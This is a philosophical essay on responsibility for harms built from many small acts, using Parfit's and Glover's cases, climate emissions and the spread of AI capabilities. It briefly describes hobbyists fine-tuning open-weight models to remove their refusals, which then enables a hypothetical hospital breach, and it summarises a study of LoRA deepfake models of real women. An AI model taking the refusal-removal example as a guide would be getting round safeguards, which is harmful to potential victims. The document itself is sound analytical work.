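# Responsibility for Many Small Contributions to the Spread of Risky Technology

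## The problem of small contributions

Some harms, such as overfishing and city smog, come about only because many people each do something small. Together their acts do grave damage, but each person can truthfully say that their own act made no noticeable difference. Moral philosophers and lawyers have argued for decades about who is responsible in such cases. People plainly did the damage, so it seems wrong to hold nobody responsible, but it is hard to say what any one of them did wrong. Nefsky, in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, finds the same difficulty in everyday shopping. If enough people bought differently, they could reduce a serious environmental harm, yet for many products it is doubtful that one purchase more or less changes anything.

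The spread of artificial intelligence (AI) raises the problem in a newer form. A dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems, may start out in a few well-funded laboratories and end up within reach of almost anyone, often without any single decision causing this. Companies publish models, hobbyists alter them, websites host the files, and data centres rent out the machines that run them. Many of these contributors could say that their own part was small, or that someone else would have done the same. Whether that is a good excuse depends partly on facts about AI and partly on the answer to a puzzle that philosophers had already examined using examples about beans, guns and electric switches.

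### Bandits and torturers

Edmonds (2025) gives a low-stakes example. A sign in a garden asks visitors to keep off the grass. If everyone ignored it, they would ruin the lawn, but one person who walks across at night makes no visible difference. What harm has that person done?

The philosopher Jonathan Glover made the problem harder to dismiss with an example in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". As retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), 100 bandits descend on a village where 100 tribesmen are eating lunch. Each bandit eats one man's lunch, plainly wronging him. A week later the bandits return, hungry but with some qualms, and notice that every lunch consists of 100 beans. This time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The pleasure in one bean falls below what Glover called the discrimination threshold, the smallest change a person can detect,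 so no villager could notice what any one bandit did. Together the bandits have still eaten 10,000 beans, and the villagers are just as hungry as after the first raid.

Glover concluded that a harm too small to detect still counts as a fraction of a detectable one. If it takes a hundred acts like mine to cause a detectable harm, I have caused one hundredth of it. He called this the principle of divisibility. Each bandit in his example has done a hundredth of the harm of a lost lunch to each of a hundred people, which adds up to the same harm as stealing one whole lunch. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, objects that Glover gives little reason to accept the principle beyond how unappealing it would be to reject it.

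Glover did not reject every excuse of this kind. According to the teaching notes in Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he defended the view that an act is not wrong if it really makes no difference to the consequences. For example, if a chemist takes a job in a weapons laboratory that someone else would otherwise take, there may be no loss at all, not even one as small as a stolen bean. But Glover warned that people conclude too quickly that an act makes no difference, because they overlook indirect effects. A vote for a losing party, for instance, may help to slow its decline.

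The philosopher Derek Parfit described a pair of cases in chapter 3 of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns a switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but the victim ends up in severe pain. In the second case, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer just as much, but no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit called these men the Harmless Torturers, and he thought it absurd to conclude that none of them acts wrongly.

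### Five mistakes in moral mathematics

Parfit traced the excuse, and some bad replies to it, to five errors:

1. Crediting each person with an equal share of the total. A hundred miners are trapped, and the weight of four people on a platform will lift them out. Four people are ready to help. If I join as a fifth, my "share" is twenty lives, which looks better than the ten I could save by myself elsewhere. In fact my joining saves nobody, and the ten die.
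2. Looking only at the effects of the single act. Two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference given what the other did, so on this way of thinking neither did wrong.
3. Ignoring very small chances. An engineer might dismiss a one-in-a-million daily risk that a reactor component will fail catastrophically. With many components in many reactors, a catastrophe would come fairly soon.
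4. Ignoring very small effects on very many people. Each fisherman on a lake who refuses to limit his catch costs each of the others only a trivial number of fish. After a few seasons none of them can feed their children.
5. Ignoring effects that nobody can perceive, which is the mistake that lets the Harmless Torturers off.

Parfit rejected the idea that only single acts count. He proposed that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, if it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On this principle, the two gunmen act wrongly because together they kill.

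The principle needs limits, or the group could include anyone. The victim would also have lived if both gunmen and Fred Astaire had acted differently, but Astaire is not one of the killers. Parfit therefore defined the group as the smallest one such that the harm would not have happened if all its members had acted differently. For the torturers, he added the condition that each must know the facts and believe that enough of the others will act. Both limits matter for AI, where it is often unclear who belongs to the relevant group and what they could have foreseen.

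Parfit (1988) retracted much of this in *What We Together Do*, an unpublished and admittedly rough draft. He wrote that "the mistake was mine" in claiming that we need to consider sets of acts. He argued that each torturer adds a little pain to each of a thousand people, and that those thousand additions are enough to make the act wrong without any appeal to the group. For the gunmen, he distinguished whether an act makes things worse from whether the person deserves blame. If neither gunman knew about the other, each is to blame because he attempted murder. He found it harder to judge gunmen who fire without any agreement, each certain that the other will fire anyway, and thought that their blame would depend on their motives. This last case closely resembles that of a company that releases a risky product because its rivals are sure to do the same.

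The revised view depends on small acts making real differences, and philosophers still dispute this. Barnett's *No Free Lunch* argues that they do, using the example of 10,000 thirsty travellers on a staircase, one to a step. Each step has a canteen. The bottom canteen holds one drop, the next holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. The traveller at the bottom proposes that everyone else move down one step while she goes to the top, leaving the canteens where they are. If one drop can never affect anybody's thirst, nobody loses by this and she gains nearly a pint, so the total suffering must fall. But the arrangement is the same as before, with one traveller to each canteen, so Barnett concludes that a single drop must be able to make a difference. Spiekermann is more willing to accept that people cannot feel any single small change, just as a row of colour patches can pass from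 green to orange although no one can tell any patch from its neighbour. He would judge an act by what it might do in combination with other people's free choices. Others, such as Shelly Kagan, appeal to the chance that any one act will make the difference.

For AI, the puzzle about imperceptible pain is probably less pressing than the one about the gunmen. People whose hospital loses its records to a cyberattack will notice the harm, but they may never learn whether any particular release or alteration of a model made the attack possible.

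### How an AI capability spreads

An AI model of the kind now in wide use is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers train the model by having a computer adjust these numbers repeatedly until the outputs improve.

A company can keep an AI model's weights (its trained parameters) private and let customers use the model over the internet. It can then refuse a customer or quickly change the model. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, making it an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and alter. Once other people have copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

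Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. A fine-tune is either the act of doing this or the resulting model. Fine-tuning normally takes far less work than building a model from scratch. A clinic might fine-tune a model on medical notes, while someone else might fine-tune one to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

Training and using a model both take computing work, called compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations. Some developers own the machines that do this work, and many rent them from cloud companies. A cloud company can therefore contribute to what a model does without having seen the model.

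Capability diffusion is the spread of the ability to do something from a few actors to many. A contribution is one actor's release, fine-tune, hosting or use of compute that plays a part in that spread. Contributions tend to build on one another. Suppose a company publishes a model that can find flaws in software but refuses to exploit them. A hobbyist fine-tunes away the refusals, a website hosts the new file, and a stranger rents a few hours of compute and breaks into a hospital's network. *Collective and Distributed Responsibility*, a set of course notes from the Alan Turing Institute, describes a milder version of this dependence in ordinary AI projects, where teams reuse other people's data and trained models and run them on other people's machines. This dependence makes it hard to decide who is responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The notes suggest that particular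 people can still have some duties, such as checking a borrowed model before reusing it.

Contributions to diffusion may not add up the way the beans do. In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand wounded men in the desert. While the cart has room, each pint gives every man a little more to drink. Once it is full, any further pint is wasted. A fine-tune that makes a model slightly better at some harmful task is like a pint poured in while there is room. A release that duplicates what people can already download may be more like a pint poured into a full cart, though someone would have to show that the release really makes no difference.

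### Cause, blame and duty

The excuse "it would have happened anyway" relies on the legal but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, uses a slightly broader notion of causal dependence, which also covers a harm that would have happened in a different way or at a different time. Suppose a release brings a dangerous capability forward by six months, but the capability was coming regardless. Under the but-for test the release did not cause the resulting harm, but the harm still depends on the release in Petersson's sense.

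The but-for test gives strange results under overdetermination, where more contributions are present than the harm needs, so removing one changes nothing. If two gunmen each fire a fatal shot, the victim would have died without either one's shot, so the test implies that neither gunman caused the death. The legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whom Parfit cites, thought that the test fails in such cases unless one also asks whether an act would normally have been sufficient for the harm.

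Even a good account of who caused a harm doesn't settle what kind of responsibility they have. Blame concerns what someone did and what they knew or intended at the time. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to prevent or repair a harm, and people can have it without being to blame. A cloud company that could not have known what a customer was running may still have a duty to cut the customer off once it finds out. Under strict liability, a further legal category, people must answer for damage simply because they caused it. As Petersson observes, strict liability belongs mainly to areas of law concerned with compensation and prevention, and it is a poor guide to who deserves blame.

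Shared responsibility falls on the individual contributors, each in part, while collective responsibility belongs to the group itself. Philosophers disagree about whether collective responsibility exists. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, the main division is between those who think that only individual human beings can be morally responsible and those who think that a group such as a corporation can be responsible independently of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* covers a separate dispute over whether and how a group's responsibility, if it exists, passes down to its members.

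Parfit denied that there is a fixed quantity of blame to divide among the people who share responsibility for a harm. Two people who commit a murder together, for example, do not each deserve half the blame that one would deserve for committing it alone. Similarly, if a thousand people contribute to a harm, it doesn't follow that each bears a thousandth of the blame.

### Groups that never organised

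Unlike a company, the people who spread an AI capability mostly have no shared directors or way of making decisions. In 1970 the philosopher Virginia Held considered such "random collections" of individuals, including bystanders to a strangling on the subway, and thought that they could be morally responsible for failing to act together. Her conditions, which Doan quotes in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*, are that the action needed is "obvious to the reasonable person" and its expected outcome clearly favourable. Held also thought that someone who sees that a political system obviously needs changing, but not how, may instead be responsible for the collection's failure to turn itself into a group able to decide.

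It is less clear what this means for each bystander. *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* holds that each passenger is to blame for not trying to gather the others, even if nobody is to blame for not stepping in alone. Held later wrote that a random gathering's responsibility is distributed among its members. Radenovic (2024) calls that wording careless, because people who calmly watch someone drown do not divide the responsibility between them.

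Petersson doubts that scattered individuals can be blamed for a collective failure without some form of joint agency. If a person dies trapped under a girder that any two people could have lifted, then in purely causal terms every pair who did not lift it is equally involved in the death, including pairs who had never heard of the accident. He argues that identifying who deserves blame requires finding something in their attitudes that ties them to the group's failure. This would make it hard to blame scattered developers who never thought of themselves as acting together, although it leaves open whether each has a duty to start doing so.

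Doan has nearly the opposite worry, that people who contribute to climate change will hardly ever be responsible for anything if they are responsible only for failing to carry out an obvious plan. Held's bystanders are innocent strangers facing a simple emergency with one clear remedy, whereas these people help to cause the problem and have no ready-made solution. Held's remark about forming a group that can decide partly addresses this worry, but she still required the need for some action to be obvious, and AI developers do not agree even on whether action is needed.

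## Greenhouse gas emissions as the standard case

Philosophers writing about small contributions argue about climate change more than any other real case. Almost everyone emits some greenhouse gas, and nobody notices the effect of any one person's emissions, but together they do enormous damage. Scientists also know a good deal about how these emissions combine, so there is an estimate of what a contribution of carbon dioxide does, whereas in Parfit's Harmless Torturers we have to stipulate what one turn of a switch does.

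### How emissions add up

Carbon dioxide stays in the air long enough for winds to mix it around the globe, so a tonne emitted in Leeds warms the planet as much as a tonne emitted in Lagos. The date of an emission matters more than the place. The philosopher John Broome explains in *Utilitarianism and Climate Change* (2023) that emitting a tonne earlier or later makes little difference to how warm the world eventually gets, but changes how soon it gets there. Other gases need separate treatment because some trap much more heat and some leave the air much sooner.

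The best-known estimate of the combined effect comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) reports a near-linear relationship between the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted and the warming it causes. The best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C.

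Dividing 0.45 °C by 1,000 billion tonnes gives 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C of warming per tonne, a little under half a trillionth of a degree, which is too small for any thermometer to register. Broome gives 560 tonnes as a typical lifetime total for a European, which would cause about a quarter of a billionth of a degree of warming.

The relationship is nearly linear because two effects roughly cancel. Each added tonne traps slightly less extra heat than the one before, since the carbon dioxide already in the air absorbs much of the radiation the new gas would have absorbed. But scientists expect the land and oceans to take up a smaller share of emissions as the total grows, leaving more of each later tonne in the air.

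The rule gives about the right answer for past emissions. Between 1850 and 2019 people emitted some 2,390 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which at 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes implies 1.08°C of warming. Allan and colleagues put all human-caused warming up to the 2010s at 1.07°C. The match is partly luck, because other gases added some warming and air pollution offset some.

The rule works only while the world is adding more carbon dioxide than it removes, and there is little evidence about how well it would hold if the world were removing more than it added. It also concerns temperature, not suffering. A town behind a flood wall may suffer nothing until the water comes over the top. So even if each tonne adds the same small amount of warming, it takes a further argument to show that each tonne harms anybody.

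### A drive on a Sunday

In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), Sinnott-Armstrong surveyed the moral principles that might oblige individuals to cut their emissions and concluded that no defensible principle does. His test case is someone who drives a gas-guzzling car on a Sunday afternoon for fun. The drive is not necessary for climate change, which would happen without it, and not sufficient, since one car on an otherwise clean planet would do no harm. He compared the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is about to flood from torrential rain.

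He denies only that the driver has an obligation to stay at home. According to teaching notes on *It's Not My Fault* from the College of Charleston, he accepts that it is morally better not to drive wastefully, and that people who regularly drive wastefully should perhaps feel ashamed. He also thinks governments have a duty to act on climate change.

The weak point is the word "necessary". Climate change would happen without the drive, but there would be very slightly less of it. Likewise, the river holds a quart more water than it otherwise would. Replying that nobody could detect the difference does not help. Allan and colleagues found that the drop in emissions during the 2020 pandemic had an effect on temperature that was undetectable against natural variability. If undetectable effects counted for nothing, the whole world's reductions that year would have counted for nothing too.

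This shows only that the drive adds some warming. Sinnott-Armstrong could accept that and still deny that so little warming hurts anyone. To answer him, his critics have tried to estimate how much harm a person's emissions do.

### Putting a number on the harm

In 2011, John Nolt made a well-known estimate of the harm caused by an average American's emissions. According to Kawall's *Future Harms and Current Offspring* (2011), Nolt supposed that climate change would bring suffering or death to two billion people over the next thousand years, and that the average American was responsible for roughly one two-billionth of the emissions causing it. Multiplying the two figures gives the suffering or death of one person. Kawall objects that causing a two-billionth of the harm to each of two billion people is less bad than causing the whole of the harm to one person. Given his principle of divisibility,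 Glover would presumably have sided with Nolt.

Dividing up a total has a deeper problem. Gesang, in *Utilitarianism and Heuristics*, says such calculations are not really analyses of expected utility, because they ignore how likely an act is to have any effect. Parfit's mine example shows how dividing up the total can go wrong, since the fifth rescuer gets a share of the lives saved but saves nobody.

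Broome instead estimates the effect of one more tonne of carbon dioxide. He worked backwards from the published results of a detailed economic study of how heat affects death rates to the amount of life lost. He calculates that a tonne shortens people's lives by about four hours in total, averaged over the possible outcomes. The European's 560 tonnes would then take away about three months of life. He also cites an estimate that a tonne does $185 of damage in all, which would make the European's lifetime total more than $100,000.

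He acknowledges how rough this is. In an earlier paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021), he estimated that someone who emits 1,200 tonnes takes away about half a year of life if the world makes a moderate effort to limit warming, and six or seven years in a worst case. To get these figures, he had to guess how well people will adapt to heat over the next three centuries.

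Other estimates differ a great deal. Columbia University's State of the Planet reports a calculation by Bressler (2021) that every 4,434 tonnes will cause one death by 2100, which works out at 0.29 deaths for the lifetime emissions of one American. At Broome's four hours a tonne, that amount would shorten lives by a total of only about two years. In Broome's worst case the total would be 22 to 26 years, so much of the disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about how hot the world will get.

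A 25-mile Sunday drive in an inefficient car emits about 14 kilograms of carbon dioxide. At Nolt's rate, that amounts to around six hours of serious harm to one person, and at Broome's, to about three and a half minutes of lost life. Nolt's estimate is about a hundred times larger partly because he counts suffering as well as death and includes harms over the next thousand years. On Broome's figures, though, it isn't obvious that the drive does more harm than good. At $185 a tonne, the damage is about $2.60, which plenty of people would pay for a pleasant afternoon.

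Broome does not think this excuses the driver. He holds that justice forbids harming others for one's own benefit, even when the benefit is larger than the harm. So it matters whether the drive really harms anyone or merely adds to an average.

Broome argues that one person's emissions may do real harm because the atmosphere is chaotic. It is so unstable that a small disturbance can, over weeks or years, change the course of a storm on the other side of the world. Meteorologists do not know whether a butterfly's flapping wings are enough, since the air's viscosity may damp out such a small disturbance, but a car stirs up far more air than a butterfly. In *Writings on Climate Change* (2024), Broome sums up his position by saying that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm.

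The critique *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* objects that this argument proves too much. If a car can redirect a hurricane, so can a bicycle, or a decision to stay in and open the windows. Chaos could also steer the hurricane away from a city as easily as towards it, so it cannot by itself give anyone a reason to drive less. The reason has to be that extra carbon dioxide makes the average outcome worse. Broome gave a simpler argument for this in reply to another critic. Total harm is roughly proportional to total emissions, so each person's emissions cause their share of it.

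### Thresholds and buffers

Suppose that rising emissions cause harm in jumps, as when a river tops its bank. Then most tonnes would do no harm and a few would do a great deal. Kagan (2011) gives an argument for cases of this kind in *Do I Make a Difference?*, using supermarket chickens as his example.

A butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens each time he has sold 25, so most purchases change nothing. But a shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, which causes 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered one chicken for each one he sold. The size of the crate makes no difference, because if each holds n chickens, the shopper has a 1 in n chance of causing n chickens to suffer, and the expected harm is still one chicken.

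Kagan then corrects a simplification in this story. If exactly 25 people buy chickens that day, any of them could have prevented the order by staying away, so all 25 make a difference, not just the 25th. If 67 people buy chickens, none of them makes a difference, because 66 sales would have led to the same two crates. A shopper therefore makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, and with no other information, the chance of that is still 1 in 25.

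The argument applies to emissions if we replace chickens with tonnes. If every n tonnes cause one more flood, and the flood does n units of harm, then each tonne does one unit of expected harm. Nolt's method of shares would give the same answer, but Kagan reaches it without dividing up the total. He rejects the idea that each of n people is responsible for one nth of a bad result. He calls this mere "bookkeeping", because knowing someone's share doesn't tell us what their act changed.

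Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, thinks that the 1 in n estimate is usually wrong. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 5,000 more the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, each buyer should expect to cause about one more shirt to be printed. But anyone who knows Richard's sales figures knows that the total will almost certainly stop well short of 18,000. The chance that one purchase pushes sales past 18,000 is therefore far below 1 in 5,000, and the expected effect of that purchase is close to zero.

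Kagan's calculation therefore works only if the buyer has no idea how near the threshold is. Budolfson argues that in real markets buyers usually have some idea. For example, shops and wholesalers always throw some meat away, and this slack absorbs the effect of one customer more or less. The slack can be small, as long as it is reliably there.

Budolfson's examples concern supply chains and voting, and how well they fit emissions depends on the act. A passenger who gives up a seat on a plane may save hardly any fuel, because the airline will probably fly the route anyway. The Sunday driver, by contrast, directly causes emissions by burning petrol. Household electricity is more debatable. Budolfson claims that turning off the lights has essentially no expected effect on how much power the generators produce, because the change is lost among the insignificant digits when the company adds up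 its meter readings. But a change lost in the readings could still affect generation, because grids can store only a limited amount of power. Generators therefore have to roughly match what people use, so on average lower use should mean less generation.

There is much less slack once the gas is in the air. The land and oceans take up about 56 per cent of each year's emissions, and that proportion has stayed nearly constant for six decades. They therefore absorb a little over half of a small rise in emissions and leave the rest in the air, whereas Richard's spare T-shirts absorb the whole of a small rise in sales.

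The remaining thresholds are in the harm itself. If a particular flood wall has metres to spare, Budolfson's point applies to that wall. But a tonne of carbon dioxide slightly affects every coast, harvest and heatwave for a very long time, and nobody can say that all of them are a safe distance from their next threshold. Kagan's assumption of ignorance therefore seems to me much more reasonable for emissions than for Richard's T-shirts.

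### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky is less confident that expected harm can settle whether individuals must cut their emissions. She argues that this approach faces a dilemma. If the chance of doing harm is too small, the approach implies that nobody has an obligation to cut back. If the chance is large enough to make one drive for pleasure wrong, the approach implies that almost every other optional drive is wrong too, which seems too strict.

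Nefsky proposes instead that an act can help to bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it, as long as the act is not superfluous. Roughly, this means that when the person acts, the outcome could still fail to come about, partly because too few people acted in this way. Someone who cuts their emissions while it is still open whether the world will avoid some level of warming can meet this condition, but the fifth person on the miners' platform cannot, because four are already enough. Nefsky thinks the resulting duty leaves people some choice about when and how to help, much as a duty to give to charity does.

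This view matches how many people think about voting or joining a campaign. But a sceptic can ask why anyone should care about helping if the result would be the same either way. The view also gives no measure of how strong the reason to help is, so it can't settle whether the driver should give up the car or put the same effort into something else. It may also be less necessary for emissions than for other cases, because if each tonne really adds a little warming, people who cut their emissions both help and make a difference.

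### Shares for the largest producers

The warming from one person's car is far too small to pick out, but that from a major oil company is large enough to model. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated what 111 fossil fuel producers have cost the world through extreme heat. They worked in four steps:

1. They took each company's emissions from a public database, counting the fuel its customers burned as well as its own operations.
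2. They ran a simple climate model more than 1,000 times with all the world's emissions, and then again with one company's emissions left out. The difference between the runs is the warming due to that company.
3. They used the results of 80 larger climate simulations to convert global warming into a change in the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each region.
4. They applied a statistical relationship between extreme heat and economic growth to estimate how much income each region lost between 1991 and 2020.

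The losses, in trillions of 2020 US dollars, were as follows.

| Producer | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | 2.05 | 0.85–3.64 |
| Gazprom | 2.00 | 0.83–3.55 |
| Chevron | 1.98 | 0.79–3.57 |
| ExxonMobil | 1.91 | 0.77–3.43 |
| BP | 1.45 | 0.59–2.60 |
| All 111 producers | 28 | 12–49 |

The IPCC's rule of 0.45°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide offers a rough check on the second step. Chevron's fuel produced 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon between 1920 and 2020, or about 52 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. By this rule, that much carbon dioxide causes 0.023°C of warming. Callahan and Mankin's model, which also includes methane, gives about 0.025°C.

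Leaving out one contributor at a time is a but-for test, which fails in cases like that of Parfit's two gunmen. It works here because the losses rise almost linearly with emissions. Investor-owned and state-owned companies each account for about $14 trillion, and together they account for the full $28 trillion. Each additional percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 adds about $834 billion. That is roughly $35 per tonne when divided over the carbon dioxide alone, for one type of damage over thirty years.

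The ranges are wide, with the top more than four times the bottom, but even the 99 per cent ranges for the five largest companies exclude zero. Estimates for single events are less certain. For the Russian heatwave of 2010, the estimate for Chevron runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. The method also covers only heat. Dartmouth's *Science lays out framework to assess climate liability of fossil fuel majors* notes that people in western North Carolina, where Hurricane Helene did more than $50 billion of damage in 2024, could not readily use it.

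Some of the choices behind the figures are moral or legal. An emitter responsible for 5 per cent of global emissions caused $4.2 trillion in losses if the count starts in 1850; $3.3 trillion if it starts in 1977, when ExxonMobil first successfully projected global warming; and $2.5 trillion if it starts in 1990, around when scientists reached a consensus on climate change. Callahan and Mankin leave the choice of start date to the courts. They do not subtract the benefits of the fuel, and they hold the global oil trade fixed, so they set aside the objection that a rival would have sold the same oil.

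Counting customers' emissions also means that the same tonne could appear in an oil company's total, a driver's and a country's. Each total may be a reasonable estimate of the difference that contributor made, but adding them together would count the tonne three times. These estimates also don't show how to divide responsibility between the driver and the oil company.

### The "drop in the ocean" in court

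Defendants in climate cases often argue that their emissions are too small a part of the total to matter. The Netherlands, which produces about half of one per cent of the world's emissions, made this argument when the Urgenda Foundation, a Dutch environmental group, sued it for doing too little. Urgenda won in 2015, and in December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order requiring the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

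The court rejected the argument about size for two reasons. First, accepting it would let every country escape its part of the responsibility by pointing to its own small share or to other countries' failures. Second, no reduction is negligible, because each one leaves more room in the remaining carbon budget. The first reason would apply even if a single contribution changed nothing. The second depends on how emissions cause warming, and would not hold for Richard's T-shirts.

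Urgenda sought a duty to prevent harm, so it did not have to trace any particular flood to Dutch emissions. Claims for money are harder to win. *Scientists Tally Oil Majors' Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (Insurance Journal, May 2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate lawsuits worldwide had succeeded, and that none of those had led to liability damages. One alternative to the but-for test is to make emitters pay in proportion to the risk they added. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, two-thirds of the present risk is due to warming, and emitters could together owe two-thirds of the damage. But Callahan and Mankin warn that courts may be reluctant to give up the traditional test, and that a company's share of warming may differ from its share of a particular injury.

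In its advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' highest court, accepted that the link between one state's conduct and climate damage is more tenuous than with local pollution, but held that it is not impossible to establish. A state seeking compensation would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain connection between the wrongful act and the injury, which courts would assess case by case. The judges also said that existing law covers cases where several states are responsible, and that an injured state may bring a claim against each of them.

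Under the opinion, a state acts unlawfully when it breaches an obligation, for example by failing to take proper care to regulate emissions within its territory. Emitting greenhouse gases is not unlawful in itself. An injured state can establish a breach without proving what damage the breach caused, and needs to prove causation only when it seeks reparation. The opinion is not binding. It removes the defence that there are too many contributors for any of them to be responsible, but leaves later cases to decide what share each one owes.

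### Budgets and offsets

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit while keeping warming below a chosen limit. The idea makes sense only because warming closely follows the total emitted over time. Allan and colleagues put the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. The estimate also depends on what happens to other gases, on feedbacks such as thawing permafrost, and on whether warming continues after emissions reach net zero. The uncertainty about past warming alone is 550 billion tonnes in either direction, more than the whole budget.

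Broome points out that there is no distinct temperature at which climate change becomes dangerous, and that governments arrived at their target through international politics. A global emissions budget also doesn't determine how much each country may emit. Dividing it equally per person would favour India, while dividing it according to present emissions would favour the United States. We can say that a country has used more than its share only once there is some agreement on how to set the shares.

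Offsets rely on the assumption that tonnes of greenhouse gas are interchangeable. Someone who emits a tonne pays for a project that removes a tonne from the air or prevents someone else from emitting one, perhaps by planting trees or supplying efficient cooking stoves. Broome puts the price of a reliable offset at around $10 a tonne, so the Sunday driver could offset the drive's 14 kilograms for about 14 cents. Even if the pleasure of the drive outweighs the harm, refusing to pay that seems hard to justify.

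The physical assumption is fairly sound for removals. Allan and colleagues estimate that removing carbon dioxide lowers the amount in the air by about as much as emitting the same quantity raises it, or at worst by about 10 per cent less. The practical assumptions are less secure. The project must be one that would not have gone ahead without the money, and the carbon must stay out of the air, but a forest that stores it may burn down. Paying someone else not to emit also leaves the buyer's own tonne in the air, and the world as a whole can reach net zero only by removing whatever it continues to emit.

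Offsets are also a poor choice for someone who only wants to do the most good. Broome estimates that $10 spent on offsets saves about four hours of life, while $10 given to a good malaria charity saves more than 500. His case for offsetting is based on the duty not to harm others, which a donation to a different cause does not fulfil.

That case conflicts with his argument from chaos, as Tim Campbell observes in Roussos and Bowman's collection. Campbell imagines people trapped in a tank that is slowly filling with water. If a visitor pours in a litre and immediately removes one, the level is unchanged and the visitor seems to have done no harm. But if the atmosphere is chaotic, emitting a tonne in one place and removing one in another will still change the weather, and may kill somebody who would otherwise have lived. Offsetting therefore cannot guarantee that a person does no harm.

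Campbell's solution is that the duty is to avoid imposing risk. A driver who buys a reliable offset may still change which town a storm hits, but does not make such storms more likely overall. On this view, an unreliable offset fulfils only part of the duty. If it has a one in three chance of failing, the driver has left a third of the expected harm in place and would need to buy 50% more offsets to cover it.

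## Fine-tuned image models that depict real people

Since 2022, people have shared tens of thousands of image models fine-tuned to depict particular women, and many seem intended for sexual pictures that the women never agreed to. Many people contribute to the harm, as with climate change, but the victims are easy to identify. Anyone who makes or downloads one of these models knows whom it depicts, whereas nobody can name the person a Sunday drive harms, if it harms anyone.

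### Making a model of one person

A text-to-image model turns a written description into a picture. Two well-known families, Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux, are open-weight, so people can run them on their own computers without the filters a company can put on its website.

Hobbyists who want a good likeness of a particular person usually fine-tune a model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Suppose W is one of the model's tables of weights, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. LoRA uses W + BA in place of W, where B has 1,000 rows and, say, 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Only B and A are trained, and together they contain 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W, so a good home computer can do the training. The add-on is useless without the base model, so everyone who makes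 one relies on the company that released that model.

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found uploaders who reported using as few as 20 pictures of a person to train a model, and an online video advertising that training takes 15 minutes on a machine with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The researchers didn't train any models themselves, so the 15-minute figure is the video maker's claim. Still, people could hardly have shared so many models if they were difficult to make.

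### What the study counted

The researchers began with Civitai, a website where people share image models and tag their own uploads. They collected every model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. On a first look, nearly all of these appeared to be meant for producing realistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers counted them all as deepfake models. There were 34,439, and users had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since the site launched in November 2022.

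They then examined a smaller set by hand. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models of all kinds, for variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, and left out models with few downloads, which gave them 15,349 models. From the names and descriptions, they judged that 2,081 were meant to depict real people, 1,884 of them on Civitai and 197 on Hugging Face. The finding that 96% depict women comes from this smaller set. Among the models tagged "Celebrity", 6,883 were also tagged "female" and only 99 "male".

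Some of the people depicted are not famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had tags referring to Instagram, and one of the people they depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

All this evidence is metadata, meaning what uploaders wrote about their models and what the sites recorded. Uploaders can apply a tag wrongly or leave it off. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no pictures, so they could not say how realistic or how sexual the results would be. Nearly 5,000 of the tagged models were also tagged "sexy", but Civitai already banned sexual pictures of real people, which gave uploaders a reason not to say what a model was for. Download counts don't show how much a model was used, since one person may never open the file and another may make thousands of pictures with it. The study also could not count models that people kept to themselves or shared privately.

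### Who does most of the work

The 34,439 models came from 2,804 accounts. About half of the accounts (1,397) uploaded one model each, which together made up about 4% of the total. The other half uploaded an average of about 23 each. The busiest account uploaded 975, so Civitai would have removed less than 3% of the models by closing it. Most of the models came from at least several hundred committed hobbyists, far fewer people than drive cars but too many to blame only a handful.

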